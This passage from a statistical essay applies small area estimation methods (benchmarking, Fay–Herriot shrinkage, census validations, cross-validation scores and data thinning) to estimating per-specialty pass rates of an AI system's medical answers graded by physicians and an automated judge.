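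$$\frac1m\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2+s^2=\frac1m\sum_ie_i^2-\bar e^2+s^2.$$

The adjustment helps on average if and only if the total is closer to the truth than the average of the estimates is. It removes the shared error $\bar e$ but doesn't change the differences between the specialties' errors.

If a judge's leniency made every estimate 3 points too high, subtracting 3 points from each would correct them all. But suppose shrinkage makes rheumatology's estimate 10.5 points too high, as in the previous section's example, and another specialty's 10.5 points too low. Their average would still be correct, so comparing the estimates with the total would not reveal either error.

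When the error is uneven, benchmarking can make the estimates worse for most specialties. Suppose ten estimates are 12 points too high and the other 30 are exactly right, which also produces a 3-point gap. Subtracting 3 points from every estimate leaves the ten still 9 points too high and makes the other 30 too low by 3 points. The average squared error falls by a quarter, but 30 of the 40 estimates are now worse.

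Comparing totals for groups of specialties can expose this kind of error. If the ten faulty specialties formed one group, its 200 labels would give a pass rate with a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to make a 12-point error obvious. Errors that cancel within a group would still go undetected. Using smaller groups would reveal more of them, but the group totals would be noisier, and with only one specialty per group they would simply be the direct estimates.

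The total must also be right. If the 800 labels over-represented answers that drew complaints, benchmarking would spread that bias to all 40 specialties, including any whose estimates had been accurate.

### A proposal for AI evaluation

Benchmarking in this sense is a proposed method for AI evaluation. It would need a total from a probability sample, covering the same outputs and using the same grading standard as the domain estimates. The evaluator would also need to know how many outputs each domain contains. They should publish the original estimates and the size of the gap along with the adjusted figures.

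When the only total comes from the same labels as the domain estimates, adjusting the estimates to match it mainly makes the report consistent. A report whose overall rate agrees with its breakdown is easier to use, for example for a hospital that wants to predict how many bad answers its own mix of patients would receive. With equally large domains and smoothed variances, the estimates would need almost no adjustment.

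An external total could add information. In Okonek and Wakefield's work on child mortality, the total comes from the United Nations' national estimates, which use censuses and other records that often lack the geographic detail needed for local estimates. An AI company might similarly have had physicians grade 3,000 randomly chosen medical answers without recording the specialty. Those labels can't directly improve the estimate for rheumatology, but they would give the overall pass rate a standard error of about 0.8 points, half that from the original 800 labels. The filtering method would then close about four fifths of any gap between the average of the specialty estimates and the pass rate from the 3,000 answers.

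## What happened when survey estimates met a census

The total can match even if the estimate for rheumatology is wrong. Checking each domain's estimate requires its true value, which survey statisticians get only when a census or another full count covers the same places. Dong and Li note that comparison with a census is widely seen as the gold standard, but suitable censuses are rare. Kawano, Parker and Li explain in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) that censuses cover few variables, go out of date and are often missing in poorer countries.

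### Incomes in places with fewer than 500 people

Fay and Herriot's original estimates had such a check. Congress had directed the US Census Bureau to estimate income per person for every general-purpose local government, so that federal revenue could be shared among them. The 1970 census had asked only a fifth of households about income, which in a village of 300 people meant perhaps 20 households. For places with fewer than 500 residents, the Bureau therefore used the surrounding county's average, as Fay recalls in *The Area-Level Model* (2024).

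Fay and Herriot instead shrank each place's sample estimate toward a regression prediction based on county income and, where available, house values and tax returns. They also kept the final estimate within one standard error of the sample estimate. This limit keeps estimates for unusual places from being pulled too far toward the prediction, but it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate on average. In the invented medical data, the limit would not change rheumatology's shrunken estimate of 0.71, which is within one standard error (0.105) of the GREG estimate of 0.62.

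In 1973 the Bureau took a complete census of a random sample of small places and asked about income in 1972. Fay and Herriot updated the 1970 figures to 1972 and compared them with the full counts. The table gives the results for the 17 places with fewer than 500 people.

| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| The place's own census sample | 28.6% |
| County average | 31.6% |
| Shrunken estimate | 22.0% |

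The shrunken estimate was closer to the truth than the sample estimate in ten places and further from it in seven. The average gain was 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4, and two places account for about 70% of the total improvement, so the evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. In one place where the county average was wrong by about 100%, shrinkage raised the error from 61% to 79%.

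The Bureau nevertheless adopted the new estimates for places with fewer than 1,000 people, and Fay says that the limited special census data supported the decision. He adds that the Bureau was already producing figures for these places. The new estimates therefore only had to be better than the old ones, a less demanding standard than being good enough to publish for the first time.

### Poor children in 3,141 counties

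The 1990 census allowed a much larger check. The National Research Council's *Evaluations of County Estimates* (2000) describes how an expert panel reviewed the SAIPE program's county estimates of the number of poor children aged 5 to 17, which help determine how much federal education money each county gets. The census had asked about 1989 income, so the panel and the Census Bureau fitted the models to 1989 data and compared the results with the census in 3,141 counties.

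The main model was a regression for the logarithm of the number of poor children in a county. Its predictors were the numbers of children in poor families on tax returns, all children on tax returns, food stamp recipients, young people, and poor children in the previous census. Where a county had a usable survey result, the Bureau combined it with the prediction. The survey had found poor school-age children in only 1,028 counties, so about two thirds of the estimates were synthetic, meaning they came from the regression alone.

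| Method | Average error (children) | Average error (% of the county's census count) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 census counts, scaled to the new national total | 570 | 30.1 |
| Original model | 272 | 15.4 |
| Revised model | 268 | 16.4 |

The average county had about 2,500 poor children, so an error of 268 is about 11%. The models were clearly more accurate than the old practice of relying on the last census. In the 1,867 counties with no survey interviews, the revised model's combined estimate was only 2.8% below the census count, although overestimates in some counties could have offset underestimates in others.

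The comparison exposed a fault in the original model, which led to the revised one. The original used the population under 21 and the number of children claimed on tax returns to estimate how many young people lived in families too poor to file. But parents claim college students on returns filed from their own address, even if the students live elsewhere, so in college towns the model counted students as children of poor families. Military bases caused the same problem. Replacing the population under 21 with the population under 18 mostly removed the bias.

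| Share of residents in dormitories, barracks and other group quarters | Counties | Original model's error | Revised model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 545 | −6.7% | −2.7% |
| 1 to 4.9% | 2,187 | +0.3% | +0.7% |
| 5 to 9.9% | 299 | +2.3% | −4.4% |
| 10% or more | 110 | +14.2% | −3.2% |

The overall error figures would not have shown this. The correction reduced the average error by only four children per county and slightly raised the average percentage error. The panel argued that bias against particular kinds of county matters more than average accuracy when officials use a model repeatedly, because the same counties may lose money every time. An evaluator who tests a judge on many domains should likewise break the errors down by answer features that could mislead the judge, such as length or language.

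Other errors were predictable from earlier sections. The revised model overestimated the number of poor children by 10.4% in counties where the child poverty rate had fallen by more than 3 points since 1980, and underestimated it by 5.2% where the rate had risen most. Regression tends to miss extreme cases in this way. In the Pacific states, the estimates from all four versions of the model that the panel compared were 6.5% too high. The panel traced this to error in the state estimates, which benchmarking had passed down to the counties.

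Even modest errors can change decisions. A poverty rate of 15% made a county eligible for certain grants, and the revised model put 87.6% of counties on the same side of that line as the census did. If the census was right, the model put about one county in eight on the wrong side.

The panel had only one census to test against, since some of the tax and food stamp data did not exist for 1979. To look for persistent biases, it also compared the estimates with three-year survey averages for groups of counties in 1989, 1993 and 1995. These comparisons were very noisy. In rural counties that depended on government jobs, the model's 1989 estimate was 59% above the survey figure, while a nearly identical model's estimate for the same counties and year was 1.3% below the census figure. Without the census, a reader could easily have concluded that the model was badly wrong there.

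### School districts and a noisy census

The Bureau also had to produce estimates for school districts, about half of which had fewer than 5,000 people. It had no tax or food stamp data at that level, so it assumed that each district's share of its county's poor children had not changed since the last census and applied that share to the new county estimate.

The National Research Council's *School District Estimates* (2000) reports a test of this method on 8,810 districts, using 1980 shares to predict the 1990 census figures. The average error was 22% of the average number of poor children per district, twice the figure for counties. It ranged from 17% in districts with at least 40,000 people to 43% in the smallest. As a percentage of each district's own count, the error averaged 60%. Replacing the modelled county totals with census totals reduced the 22% figure only to 18%, so most of the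 error came from dividing each county's total among its districts.

But the census figures were uncertain too. Only about a sixth of households had answered the income questions, and the standard error of a district's count averaged 30% of the count itself. In the smallest districts it averaged 57%. If the model's error and the census's sampling error are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{average squared difference}=\text{model's MSE}+\text{census sampling variance}.$$

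For example, if estimates typically differed from the census by 40% and the census had a standard error of 30%, the model's typical error would be $\sqrt{0.40^2-0.30^2}\approx26\%$. The Census Bureau made this kind of adjustment and found that census noise accounted for much of the difference in small districts with few poor children.

### Poverty maps from satellite data

Many countries have no recent census to supply predictors, so researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict poverty from satellite images and other geographic data, such as night-time lights, roads and vegetation. These data cover every village and are cheap to update, but the accuracy of the resulting maps is disputed.

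In a 2023 paper, Merfeld and Newhouse drew samples from household censuses in four developing countries, combined them with geographic data, and compared the resulting estimates with the full censuses. Three machine-learning methods predicted more accurately than a traditional linear mixed model, and 94 to 97% of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

Corral, Henderson and Segovia were more critical in the same year. They treated a very large 2015 survey of Mexican households as a complete population and drew repeated samples from it. They found that machine learning could rival traditional methods, but the version most like existing poverty maps, which used publicly available geographic data, estimated the true poverty rates poorly and was no better than traditional methods at directing aid to the poor.

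These findings conflict less than they seem to. Merfeld and Newhouse estimated wealth in all four countries but poverty in only one, and wealth is probably easier to see from above, since a family that loses its income still has the same roof. An earlier study of Mexican municipalities, by Newhouse, Merfeld and others, found that adding satellite data gave better estimates than the survey alone, but its estimates for 2015 were less accurate than estimates for 2010 that used household census data. The choice of predictors seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

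Corral and colleagues also objected to the usual check on these maps, which compares them with survey estimates for the same areas. Those estimates are unbiased but noisy, and the comparison often favoured the wrong method. The problem is worse when the survey estimates were also used in the model. Dong and Li warn that the check then favours models that follow the noise, and the medical example is an extreme case of this.

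| Estimate | Average squared distance from the GREG estimates | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GREG | 0 | 0.0110 |
| Shrunken | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
| Regression line alone | 0.0146 | 0.0036 |

The least accurate method gets a perfect score because the check compares it with itself.

### Four checks that don't need a census

In 2001, Brown, Chambers, Heady and Heasman proposed four diagnostics while evaluating local unemployment estimates in the United Kingdom. All four compare the model's estimates with direct estimates, allowing for the noise in the direct estimates.

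The first is a regression of the direct estimates $z_i$ on the model's estimates $\tilde\theta_i$. If the model is unbiased, the fitted line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope well above 1 suggests that the model has pulled the domains' estimates too close together. The direct estimates go on the vertical axis because noise there makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it, while noise on the horizontal axis would flatten the line.

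The goodness-of-fit test asks whether the gaps are larger than the two sets of errors can explain. It adds up

$$W=\sum_i\frac{(z_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2}{d_i+\text{MSE}_i}$$

and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution. For 40 specialties, $W$ should be about 40, and a value above 55.8 is significant at the 5% level. A large value means that the model fits badly or that its reported errors are too small.

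The overlap check counts the domains in which the direct and model intervals don't overlap. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap more than 95% of the time, so the evaluator first has to narrow them. With standard errors of 0.105 and 0.052, each interval should extend about 1.46 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so that about two of the 40 pairs should fail to overlap. Because the check only counts failures, one extreme domain can't dominate it as it can dominate $W$.

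Finally, the evaluator compares totals for groups of domains, which can reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

The first three checks work as described only if the direct estimates are independent of the model's estimates. When both use the same 20 labels per specialty, the expected results change even if the model is correct. The figures below assume that the specialties' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 points.

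| Check | Expected with fresh labels | Expected with the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1.14 |
| $W$ | 40 | 24 |
| Pairs that don't overlap | 2 | 0.5 |

Reusing labels can therefore cause a false alarm in the regression, and it makes the other two checks too easy to pass. $W$ would reach 55.8 only if the average squared gap were 2.3 times its expected size.

Even with fresh labels, none of the four checks is good at finding a single bad estimate. If rheumatology's true pass rate were 14 points below the regression line, that would add less than 1 to the expected value of $W$, which varies by about 9 from sample to sample. The checks can show that a model is wrong in general, but a model that passes them may still be wrong about a particular specialty.

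### A fully graded test set as a census

AI evaluators have an advantage over survey statisticians because some test sets have a known grade for every output. An evaluator can repeatedly draw 20 labels per domain from such a set and compare each method's estimates with the full results, as in the study of phi-4's answers. Such comparisons are a good way to find programming errors and discard estimators that fail even under favourable conditions.

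Results on a graded test set may not carry over to the outputs the evaluator cares about. The panel that reviewed the county estimates likewise worried that a comparison for 1989 might have turned out differently for 1993. The graded outputs may come from an older system whose mistakes were easier for a judge to spot. If the test set is public, its answers may also have been in the judge's training data.

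The best method can change when the test set is easier. Suppose specialties fall 6 points from the regression line on both an easy and a harder test set. At a pass rate of 60%, shrinking plain pass rates from 20 labels toward the line would cut the typical error by about half. At 95%, the labels are much less noisy, and shrinkage would cut the error by less than a quarter. An evaluator who tried the methods only on the easy set might decide that shrinkage wasn't worth the effort.

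Test sets with complete grades may also contain different kinds of outputs from the ones being evaluated. They often have short answers that a program can check, whereas physicians have to read the medical answers. A judge that is reliable on exam questions could misgrade a long, confident reply to a worried patient, much as the tax data were reliable in most counties but misleading in college towns.

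A check modeled on the Census Bureau's special censuses could test the methods on the right outputs. The physicians could choose five specialties at random and label another 300 answers in each, drawn at random from those they had not yet graded. Combined with the judge's grades, the new labels would give pass rates with a standard error of about 2.6 points, small enough to test estimates with a typical error of 6 points. The estimates under test must use only the original 20 labels per specialty. The check would require 1,500 new labels, nearly twice as many as the physicians have already supplied. With only five specialties, the measured mean squared error would itself have a standard error of about 60%, so the check could expose a badly wrong method but could not reliably show which of two similar methods is better.

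## Choosing an estimator when the truth is unknown

The physicians in the medical example have 800 labels and several ways to use them, and they are unlikely to label another 1,500 answers just to test the estimates. Results on other data don't settle which estimator is best. For example, adding a taxonomy improved the estimates of phi-4's accuracy but made the best PRISM estimates worse. Fogliato and colleagues knew which estimator did best in small and large groups of questions only because they already had every grade.

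The usual way to compare prediction methods is *cross-validation*. The evaluator divides the labels into, say, five *folds*, fits each method to four of them and compares its estimates with the labels in the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each fold has been held out once, then chooses the method with the smallest average squared difference. With 20 labels in rheumatology, a fold has only 4. The pass rate among 4 answers has a standard error of about 0.24, so even an estimate that matched the true pass rate exactly would typically differ from the fold's pass rate by about 24 percentage points.

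### Two kinds of bias in the naive score

For one specialty, let $\hat\theta^{(-k)}$ be a method's estimate from all the labels except fold $k$, and let $\bar y^{(k)}$ be the physicians' pass rate within fold $k$. With $K$ folds, the *naive score* is

$$S^{\text{naive}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat\theta^{(-k)}-\bar y^{(k)}\big)^2.$$

Each gap is the estimate's error minus the held-out pass rate's error. Squaring the gaps and averaging over all possible samples and splits gives

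$$\mathbb{E}[S^{\text{naive}}]=\text{MSE}+\text{Var}(\bar y^{(k)})-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\theta^{(-k)},\bar y^{(k)}).$$

The evaluator wants only the first term. (Strictly, it is the error of an estimate fitted to four fifths of the labels, which is slightly larger than the error of the final estimate.)

Kawano and colleagues divide the bias into a part that comes from splitting the sample and a part that comes from drawing it. The evaluator can estimate the first part from how much the results vary across folds. The second is harder to estimate, because the evaluator can't tell whether the physicians happened to draw too many good answers by dividing the same 20 labels differently. If they did, the folds' pass rates will be too high on average, and so will the estimates fitted to them.

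Let $S$ be the sample, $\bar y$ the pass rate over all 20 labels, $d$ its variance, and $\bar\theta$ the average of the $K$ fitted estimates. The bias is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\bar y^{(k)}\mid S)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\theta^{(-k)},\bar y^{(k)}\mid S)\big]}_{\text{from splitting}}+\underbrace{d-2\,\text{Cov}(\bar y,\bar\theta)}_{\text{from drawing}}.$$

The drawing part is $d$ for an estimate that ignores the specialty's own labels and $-d$ for one that uses nothing else.

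In a simple random sample, the held-out labels are almost independent of the others, so the covariance between $\hat\theta^{(-k)}$ and $\bar y^{(k)}$ is close to zero. The total bias is then about $Kd$ for every method, because the differences between methods in one part of the bias cancel those in the other. In rheumatology $d$ is 0.012, so the bias is 0.060, about 20 times the mean squared error of a shrunken estimate. The naive score therefore greatly overstates each method's error but still ranks the methods correctly on average.

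### Folds that preserve a survey's design

A national survey is more complicated because people in the same cluster resemble one another. For such surveys, Dong and Li developed *design-based cross-validation*, which divides the households within each cluster at random among the folds, so that every fold is a smaller version of the whole survey. They also tried assigning whole clusters to folds, but each fit then loses a fifth of the clusters, and its error predicts the error of the final estimate less well, especially in small samples. The physicians would simply divide each specialty's 20 labels at random into five groups of 4.

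Dong and Li then remove the splitting part of the bias. Their *adjusted score* is

$$S^{\text{adj}}=S^{\text{naive}}-\hat v+2\hat c,$$

where $\hat v$ is the variance of the held-out pass rates across the folds and $\hat c$ is their covariance with the fitted estimates. Multiplying this out gives a simpler expression:

$$S^{\text{adj}}=(\bar\theta-\bar y)^2+\text{the variance of the } K \text{ fitted estimates}.$$

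The adjusted score is therefore mostly the squared distance between a method's estimate and the direct estimate. The comparison with GREG in the previous section showed that this distance favours methods that follow the noise in the labels.

The table shows how large the effect could be in the medical example. It gives average scores over the 40 specialties for the physicians' plain pass rates, those rates shrunk toward the regression line, and the line alone. The calculation assumes that the line is known and that true pass rates are typically 6 points from it.

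| Estimate | Actual MSE | Naive score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.0150 | 0.0750 | 0.0030 |
| Shrunken | 0.0029 | 0.0629 | 0.0103 |
| Line alone | 0.0036 | 0.0636 | 0.0156 |

The adjusted score puts the worst method first. Dong and Li don't take such a ranking at face value. They prove that the remaining bias in the difference between two scores can't be determined from a single sample, but that it is at most about

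$$t=2\sqrt{2V(V_1+V_2)},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the direct estimate and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the two competing estimates. Their procedure names a winner only if the scores differ by more than $t$. For labels alone against the shrunken estimates, $t$ is about 0.038 and the difference is 0.007, so the procedure would rightly call the comparison inconclusive.

Comparing adjusted scores can still rule out a very poor method. Suppose an evaluator used the overall pass rate of 0.73 as the estimate for every specialty, and the true rates typically differed from it by 15 percentage points. The adjusted score for this method would be about 0.024 worse than the score for the shrunken estimates, which exceeds the threshold of 0.017.

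### Literacy in Zambia

Dong and Li used the procedure to compare three ways of estimating women's literacy in Zambia: a unit-level model, a Fay–Herriot model, and a deliberately over-smoothed version of the unit-level model, with a prior that pulled the estimates strongly toward each other.

The first test used 50 simulated surveys drawn from an artificial population with known literacy rates. In every survey, the procedure correctly ranked the ordinary unit-level model above the over-smoothed one for estimating provincial rates. The unit-level and Fay–Herriot models had similar errors, and the procedure never identified either as better overall.

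The real survey showed the same pattern. The over-smoothed model did worse than the unit-level model in all ten provinces, by more than the threshold in each. Neither the unit-level model nor the Fay–Herriot model was better overall, but the Fay–Herriot model did better in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the provinces with the highest literacy. The unit-level model had pulled their estimates further down toward the average. An evaluator who gave those two provinces more weight might therefore choose the Fay–Herriot model, so it is best to decide on the weights before seeing the scores.

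District estimates are based on fewer interviews, which raises the thresholds and leaves more comparisons undecided. Even so, the over-smoothed model lost overall, and the Fay–Herriot model beat the unit-level one in some districts. The second result is somewhat surprising, since statisticians often expect Fay–Herriot models to fail when data are this sparse. Dong and Li point out that their Fay–Herriot model used the survey weights, while their unit-level model ignored the division into urban and rural strata.

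### Leaving out whole domains

A popular alternative is to leave out one district at a time, predict its literacy rate from the other districts, and compare the prediction with the district's direct estimate. This measures how well a model predicts the rate in a district with no data, but the evaluator usually wants to know how well it estimates the rate in a district with some data.

The two can differ greatly. In the medical example, removing rheumatology's labels leaves no labels-only estimate to score for that specialty, and the shrunken estimate becomes just the line's prediction. The shrunken estimates and the line alone would therefore get identical scores, although using the labels reduces the typical error from 6.0 to 5.3 points.

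Testing models on left-out data can even rank a bad model above a good one. An over-smoothed model hardly uses a district's own data, so removing them reduces its accuracy much less than it reduces a well-calibrated model's. When Dong and Li left out whole provinces in their 50 simulated surveys, the over-smoothed model scored better every time, the opposite of the correct ranking.

In the real Zambian data, the result depended on the size of the areas. The table gives the average squared gaps.

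| Areas left out | Unit-level model | Over-smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces | 0.0233 | 0.0240 |
| Districts | 0.0256 | 0.0179 |

Someone who relied on the district figures would have chosen the model that the other procedure rejected.

### Estimating the remaining bias

In September 2026, Kawano and colleagues proposed estimating the drawing part of the bias instead of bounding it. Their *debiased score* is

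$$S^{\text{deb}}=S^{\text{adj}}-d+2\,\text{Cov}(\bar y,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the method's estimate from all the labels. The covariance measures how closely the estimate follows the direct estimate from sample to sample. It is $d$ for labels alone and zero for an estimate that ignores the specialty's labels. For a Fay–Herriot estimate that starts from the plain pass rate, it is $\gamma d$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on that pass rate. Kawano and colleagues also give formulas for GREG and for shrinkage that starts from GREG.

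The correction depends on the assumption that an estimate fitted without one fold is, on average over the possible splits, close to the estimate fitted to the whole sample. Dong and Li had derived a version of this for the difference between two methods, under certain conditions, while Kawano and colleagues assume it for each method separately.

Shrinkage violates the assumption slightly because it gives less weight to a smaller sample. In the medical example, the weight on a specialty's own pass rate is 0.23 with 20 labels but 0.19 with the 16 left after removing a fold. The debiased score would average 0.0150 for labels alone and 0.0036 for the line alone, both of which are correct. For the shrunken estimates, it would average 0.0038 instead of the correct 0.0029, wrongly ranking them just behind the line.

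For a shrunken estimate, the debiased score is the same as the unbiased error estimate discussed earlier, except for the effects of refitting on fewer labels. It is therefore also useful mainly as an average over many domains.

### A test with 63 domains

Kawano and colleagues tested the score on the PRISM conversations, for which they had every participant's rating. They drew 6,837 ratings, or about 108 for each of the 63 domains, and compared seven candidate estimators using five folds. The table shows the results for one sample, in points on the 100-point satisfaction scale, but the true errors are averages over 100 samples.

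| Candidate | Debiased score | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| GREG with judge | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| GREG with judge and conversation facts | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Shrinkage with judge | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Shrinkage with judge and conversation facts | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Taxonomy with judge | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Taxonomy with judge and conversation facts | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The score ranked all seven candidates correctly. It also showed that the taxonomy helped when the judge was the only auxiliary variable and hurt when the model included facts about the conversations. But the winner's score was 29% below its true error, so a score from a single sample can be far from the true error.

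Over the 100 samples, Kawano and colleagues compared the debiased score with three other procedures that used the same total number of labels. One was the naive score. The other two divided the labels between two independent samples, either evenly or 80 to 20, then fitted the candidates to one sample, scored them against the other, and refitted the winner to all the labels.

| Procedure | True error of chosen candidate | Rank correlation with true order | Reported error ÷ true error |
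|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased score | 1.543 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive score | 1.528 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Even split | 1.557 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| 80/20 split | 1.678 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Choosing by the naive score worked about as well as choosing by the debiased one. This result is expected from the algebra for simple random samples within domains, where the naive score's bias is nearly the same for every candidate. An evaluator who only wants to pick a method could therefore use the naive score.

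Unlike the naive score, the debiased score also shows how accurate the chosen method is. The naive score would give a typical error of about 6.1 points when the true figure was 1.5, and the evaluator might pay for thousands of unnecessary labels. Almost all of the excess comes from noise in the held-out ratings. A fold has about 22 ratings per domain, and their average has a typical error of about 5.9 points. Combining this with the fitted estimate's error of about 1.6 points gives 6.1.

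The comparison is somewhat unfair to the split samples because Kawano and colleagues scored them without subtracting the second sample's sampling variance. Dong and Li note that this subtraction gives an unbiased estimate of the error when the second sample is independent. The test therefore doesn't show how much better the debiased score is than a corrected split. Even with the correction, splitting would leave fewer labels for fitting and scoring. The 80/20 split made the worst choices, probably because it scored the candidates only once, against a fifth of the labels.

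With twice as many ratings, the results were similar. The debiased score reported 1.11 times the true error and the naive score 3.67 times.

### Splitting a published estimate in two

Sometimes an evaluator has no individual labels to split. Statistical agencies often publish only an estimate and its variance for each area, and an AI company might do the same for each medical specialty. *Data thinning* creates two independent estimates from each published one. Kawano and colleagues studied how well it works for choosing between small area models.

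Let $z$ be a domain's published estimate, $d$ its variance and $\epsilon$ the share of the information to use for fitting. The evaluator draws random noise $u$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$, then computes

$$z^{(1)}=\epsilon z+u,\qquad z^{(2)}=(1-\epsilon)z-u.$$

Dividing the first part by $\epsilon$ and the second by $1-\epsilon$ gives two estimates of the same quantity. For rheumatology, the GREG estimate is 0.622, with variance 0.0110. With $\epsilon=0.6$ and a draw of $u=0.03$, the two new estimates are 0.672 and 0.547.

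Both parts contain the sampling error in $z$, which gives them a covariance of $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$. The added noise enters them with opposite signs and contributes a covariance of $-\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$. These cancel, so the parts are independent if the estimates are normally distributed. If the published variance is too small, so is the added noise, and the parts remain positively correlated. This correlation would favour methods that follow the direct estimates closely.

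The evaluator fits each method to the first set of estimates, measures the average squared distance from its results to the second set, and subtracts the second set's variance, $d/(1-\epsilon)$. This is an unbiased estimate of the method's error, but only for data with the larger variance $d/\epsilon$.

Kawano and colleagues call the difference between that error and the error on the full data the *thinning gap*. For a Fay–Herriot model with known parameters, it is

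$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\,\gamma(\epsilon)\,\gamma\,d,$$

where $\gamma(\epsilon)$ is the weight on the direct estimate after thinning. The gap is larger for methods that rely more on a domain's own data. With $\epsilon=0.6$, thinning would raise the mean squared error of the GREG estimate from 0.0110 to 0.0183, but that of the shrunken estimate only from 0.0027 to 0.0030. The comparison therefore exaggerates the advantage of shrinkage. Models with many predictors can also look too bad, because they have more coefficients to estimate from the noisier data.

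A larger $\epsilon$ narrows the gap but leaves less information for testing. Across 40 specialties, the standard error of the GREG estimate's score would be about 0.010 with $\epsilon=0.6$ and 0.027 with $\epsilon=0.9$. Kawano and colleagues recommend setting $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and averaging over about five random splits. Averaging reduces the noise from $u$, but it can't remove the sampling error already in $z$.

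A test of the method used employment rates in 281 areas of California and treated about 1.76 million survey records as the whole population. The task was to choose how many spatial predictors, from 3 to 60, to include in a Fay–Herriot model. Using 15 gave the most accurate estimates. The table shows how far each procedure's choice typically was from 15.

| Procedure | About 47 people per area | About 78 | About 110 |
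|---|---|---|---|
| Data thinning | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| DIC | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| WAIC | 6.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Empirical simulation | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

DIC and WAIC are *information criteria*, which measure how well a model fits the data it was estimated from, with a penalty for complexity. Empirical simulation adds noise to the published estimates, refits the models and treats the published estimates as the truth. Data thinning was the most consistent procedure, but the information criteria did better in the smallest samples, where splitting the data hurts accuracy. In those samples, all the procedures chose too few predictors.

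### With 20 labels per domain

Nobody has tested the debiased score on an AI evaluation with far fewer than 108 labels per domain. The phi-4 study had only about 27, but Kawano and colleagues didn't try the score on it.

The assumption behind the score becomes less accurate as labels become scarcer. In the medical example, it would make the reported mean squared error of the shrunken estimates about 31% too high with 20 labels per specialty, compared with 15% with 108. Using more folds would reduce this error because each fit would use more of the labels, but it would also leave fewer labels in each fold. Dong and Li haven't found a number of folds that works best in general.

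Noise is a more serious limit. Averaged over the 40 specialties, the score for the shrunken estimates would have a standard error of about 0.002. That is small enough to show that they beat labels alone, whose mean squared error is 0.012 higher, but too large to separate them from the line alone, whose mean squared error differs by only 0.0007. When scores are that close, the shrunken estimates seem the safer choice because they respond to a specialty's own labels.

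The score also needs good estimates of the variance $d$ and the covariance. If all 20 answers in a specialty pass, both estimates are zero and the score subtracts nothing for label noise, so the variances need smoothing here too.

Fitting a separate PPI++ slope to each domain's few labels would distort the score as well as the standard error, because the covariance depends on the same understated errors. This would make the PPI++ estimate look better than it is. Kawano and colleagues largely avoided this by pooling the slope. Emmenegger and colleagues worked with 20 to 40 labels per task. They found that a method that split each task's labels to recalibrate the judge did worse than one that learned from other tasks, because splitting left too few labels for fitting.

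For rheumatology alone, the standard error of the debiased score would be about 0.014, roughly five times the mean squared error the score is meant to measure. The physicians can use the score to choose a method for all 40 specialties, but not to determine whether that method is the best one for rheumatology.

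## When experts disagree or no labels exist

Every method so far treats a physician's verdict as the truth, but a second physician might disagree. Suppose two physicians independently grade the same rheumatology answers and disagree on 20% of them. The count of 12 passes out of 20 then depends partly on which physician did the grading.

### Errors that one grader repeats

Census-takers had this problem with interviewers, who influence the answers they record. In 1961 Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad published the model that survey statisticians still use for it. A version for graders is

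$$y_{jk}=\mu_j+b_k+\varepsilon_{jk},$$

where $y_{jk}$ is physician $k$'s verdict on answer $j$ and $\mu_j$ is the share of all qualified physicians who would pass that answer. The target is now the average of $\mu_j$ over the 2,000 answers. The term $b_k$ is how lenient physician $k$ is compared with colleagues, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is any other disagreement about that answer, such as a slip of attention.

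Two verdicts that differ have a squared difference of 1, so the disagreement rate equals twice the combined variance of $b$ and $\varepsilon$. Survey statisticians call this combined variance the *simple response variance*, and here it is 0.10. A pass/fail label with a pass rate of 0.60 has a total variance of 0.24, which leaves 0.14 for real differences between answers.

The usual standard error already allows for graders' independent mistakes, because they make the labels scatter more. It doesn't allow for $b_k$, which shifts all of one physician's grades in the same direction. If physicians' leniency has a standard deviation of 8 points, the variance of a pass rate from one physician who grades $n$ answers is about

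$$\frac{0.234}{n}+0.0064.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the physician grades more answers.

| Answers graded by one physician | Standard error from the usual formula | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

If $G$ physicians share the work equally, the second term becomes $0.0064/G$. With four physicians, the actual standard error for 500 answers falls from 0.08 to 0.045. Design consistency doesn't help when there is only one physician, because the labels converge on that physician's pass rate.

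The problem is worse for comparisons between specialties if a different specialist grades each specialty, because differences in the graders' leniency then look like differences in quality. An evaluator fitting the Fay–Herriot model would attribute the extra scatter to real differences between specialties and estimate $\sigma^2$ as 0.0100 instead of 0.0036. The weight on rheumatology's own labels would rise from 0.25 to 0.48, but it should fall to 0.17 because of the extra noise.

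Survey agencies measure interviewer effects by assigning interviews to interviewers at random. Ten physicians could likewise each grade 80 of the 800 answers, drawn at random from all the specialties they are competent to judge. If the physicians were equally lenient, their pass rates would have a standard deviation of about 5 points by chance. With the assumed differences in leniency, the standard deviation would be about 9 points, and the evaluator would usually notice the difference. The standard error of the overall pass rate would then be 0.030 instead of the reported 0.016. Random assignment can't reveal a bias that all ten physicians share, such as reliance on the same outdated guideline.

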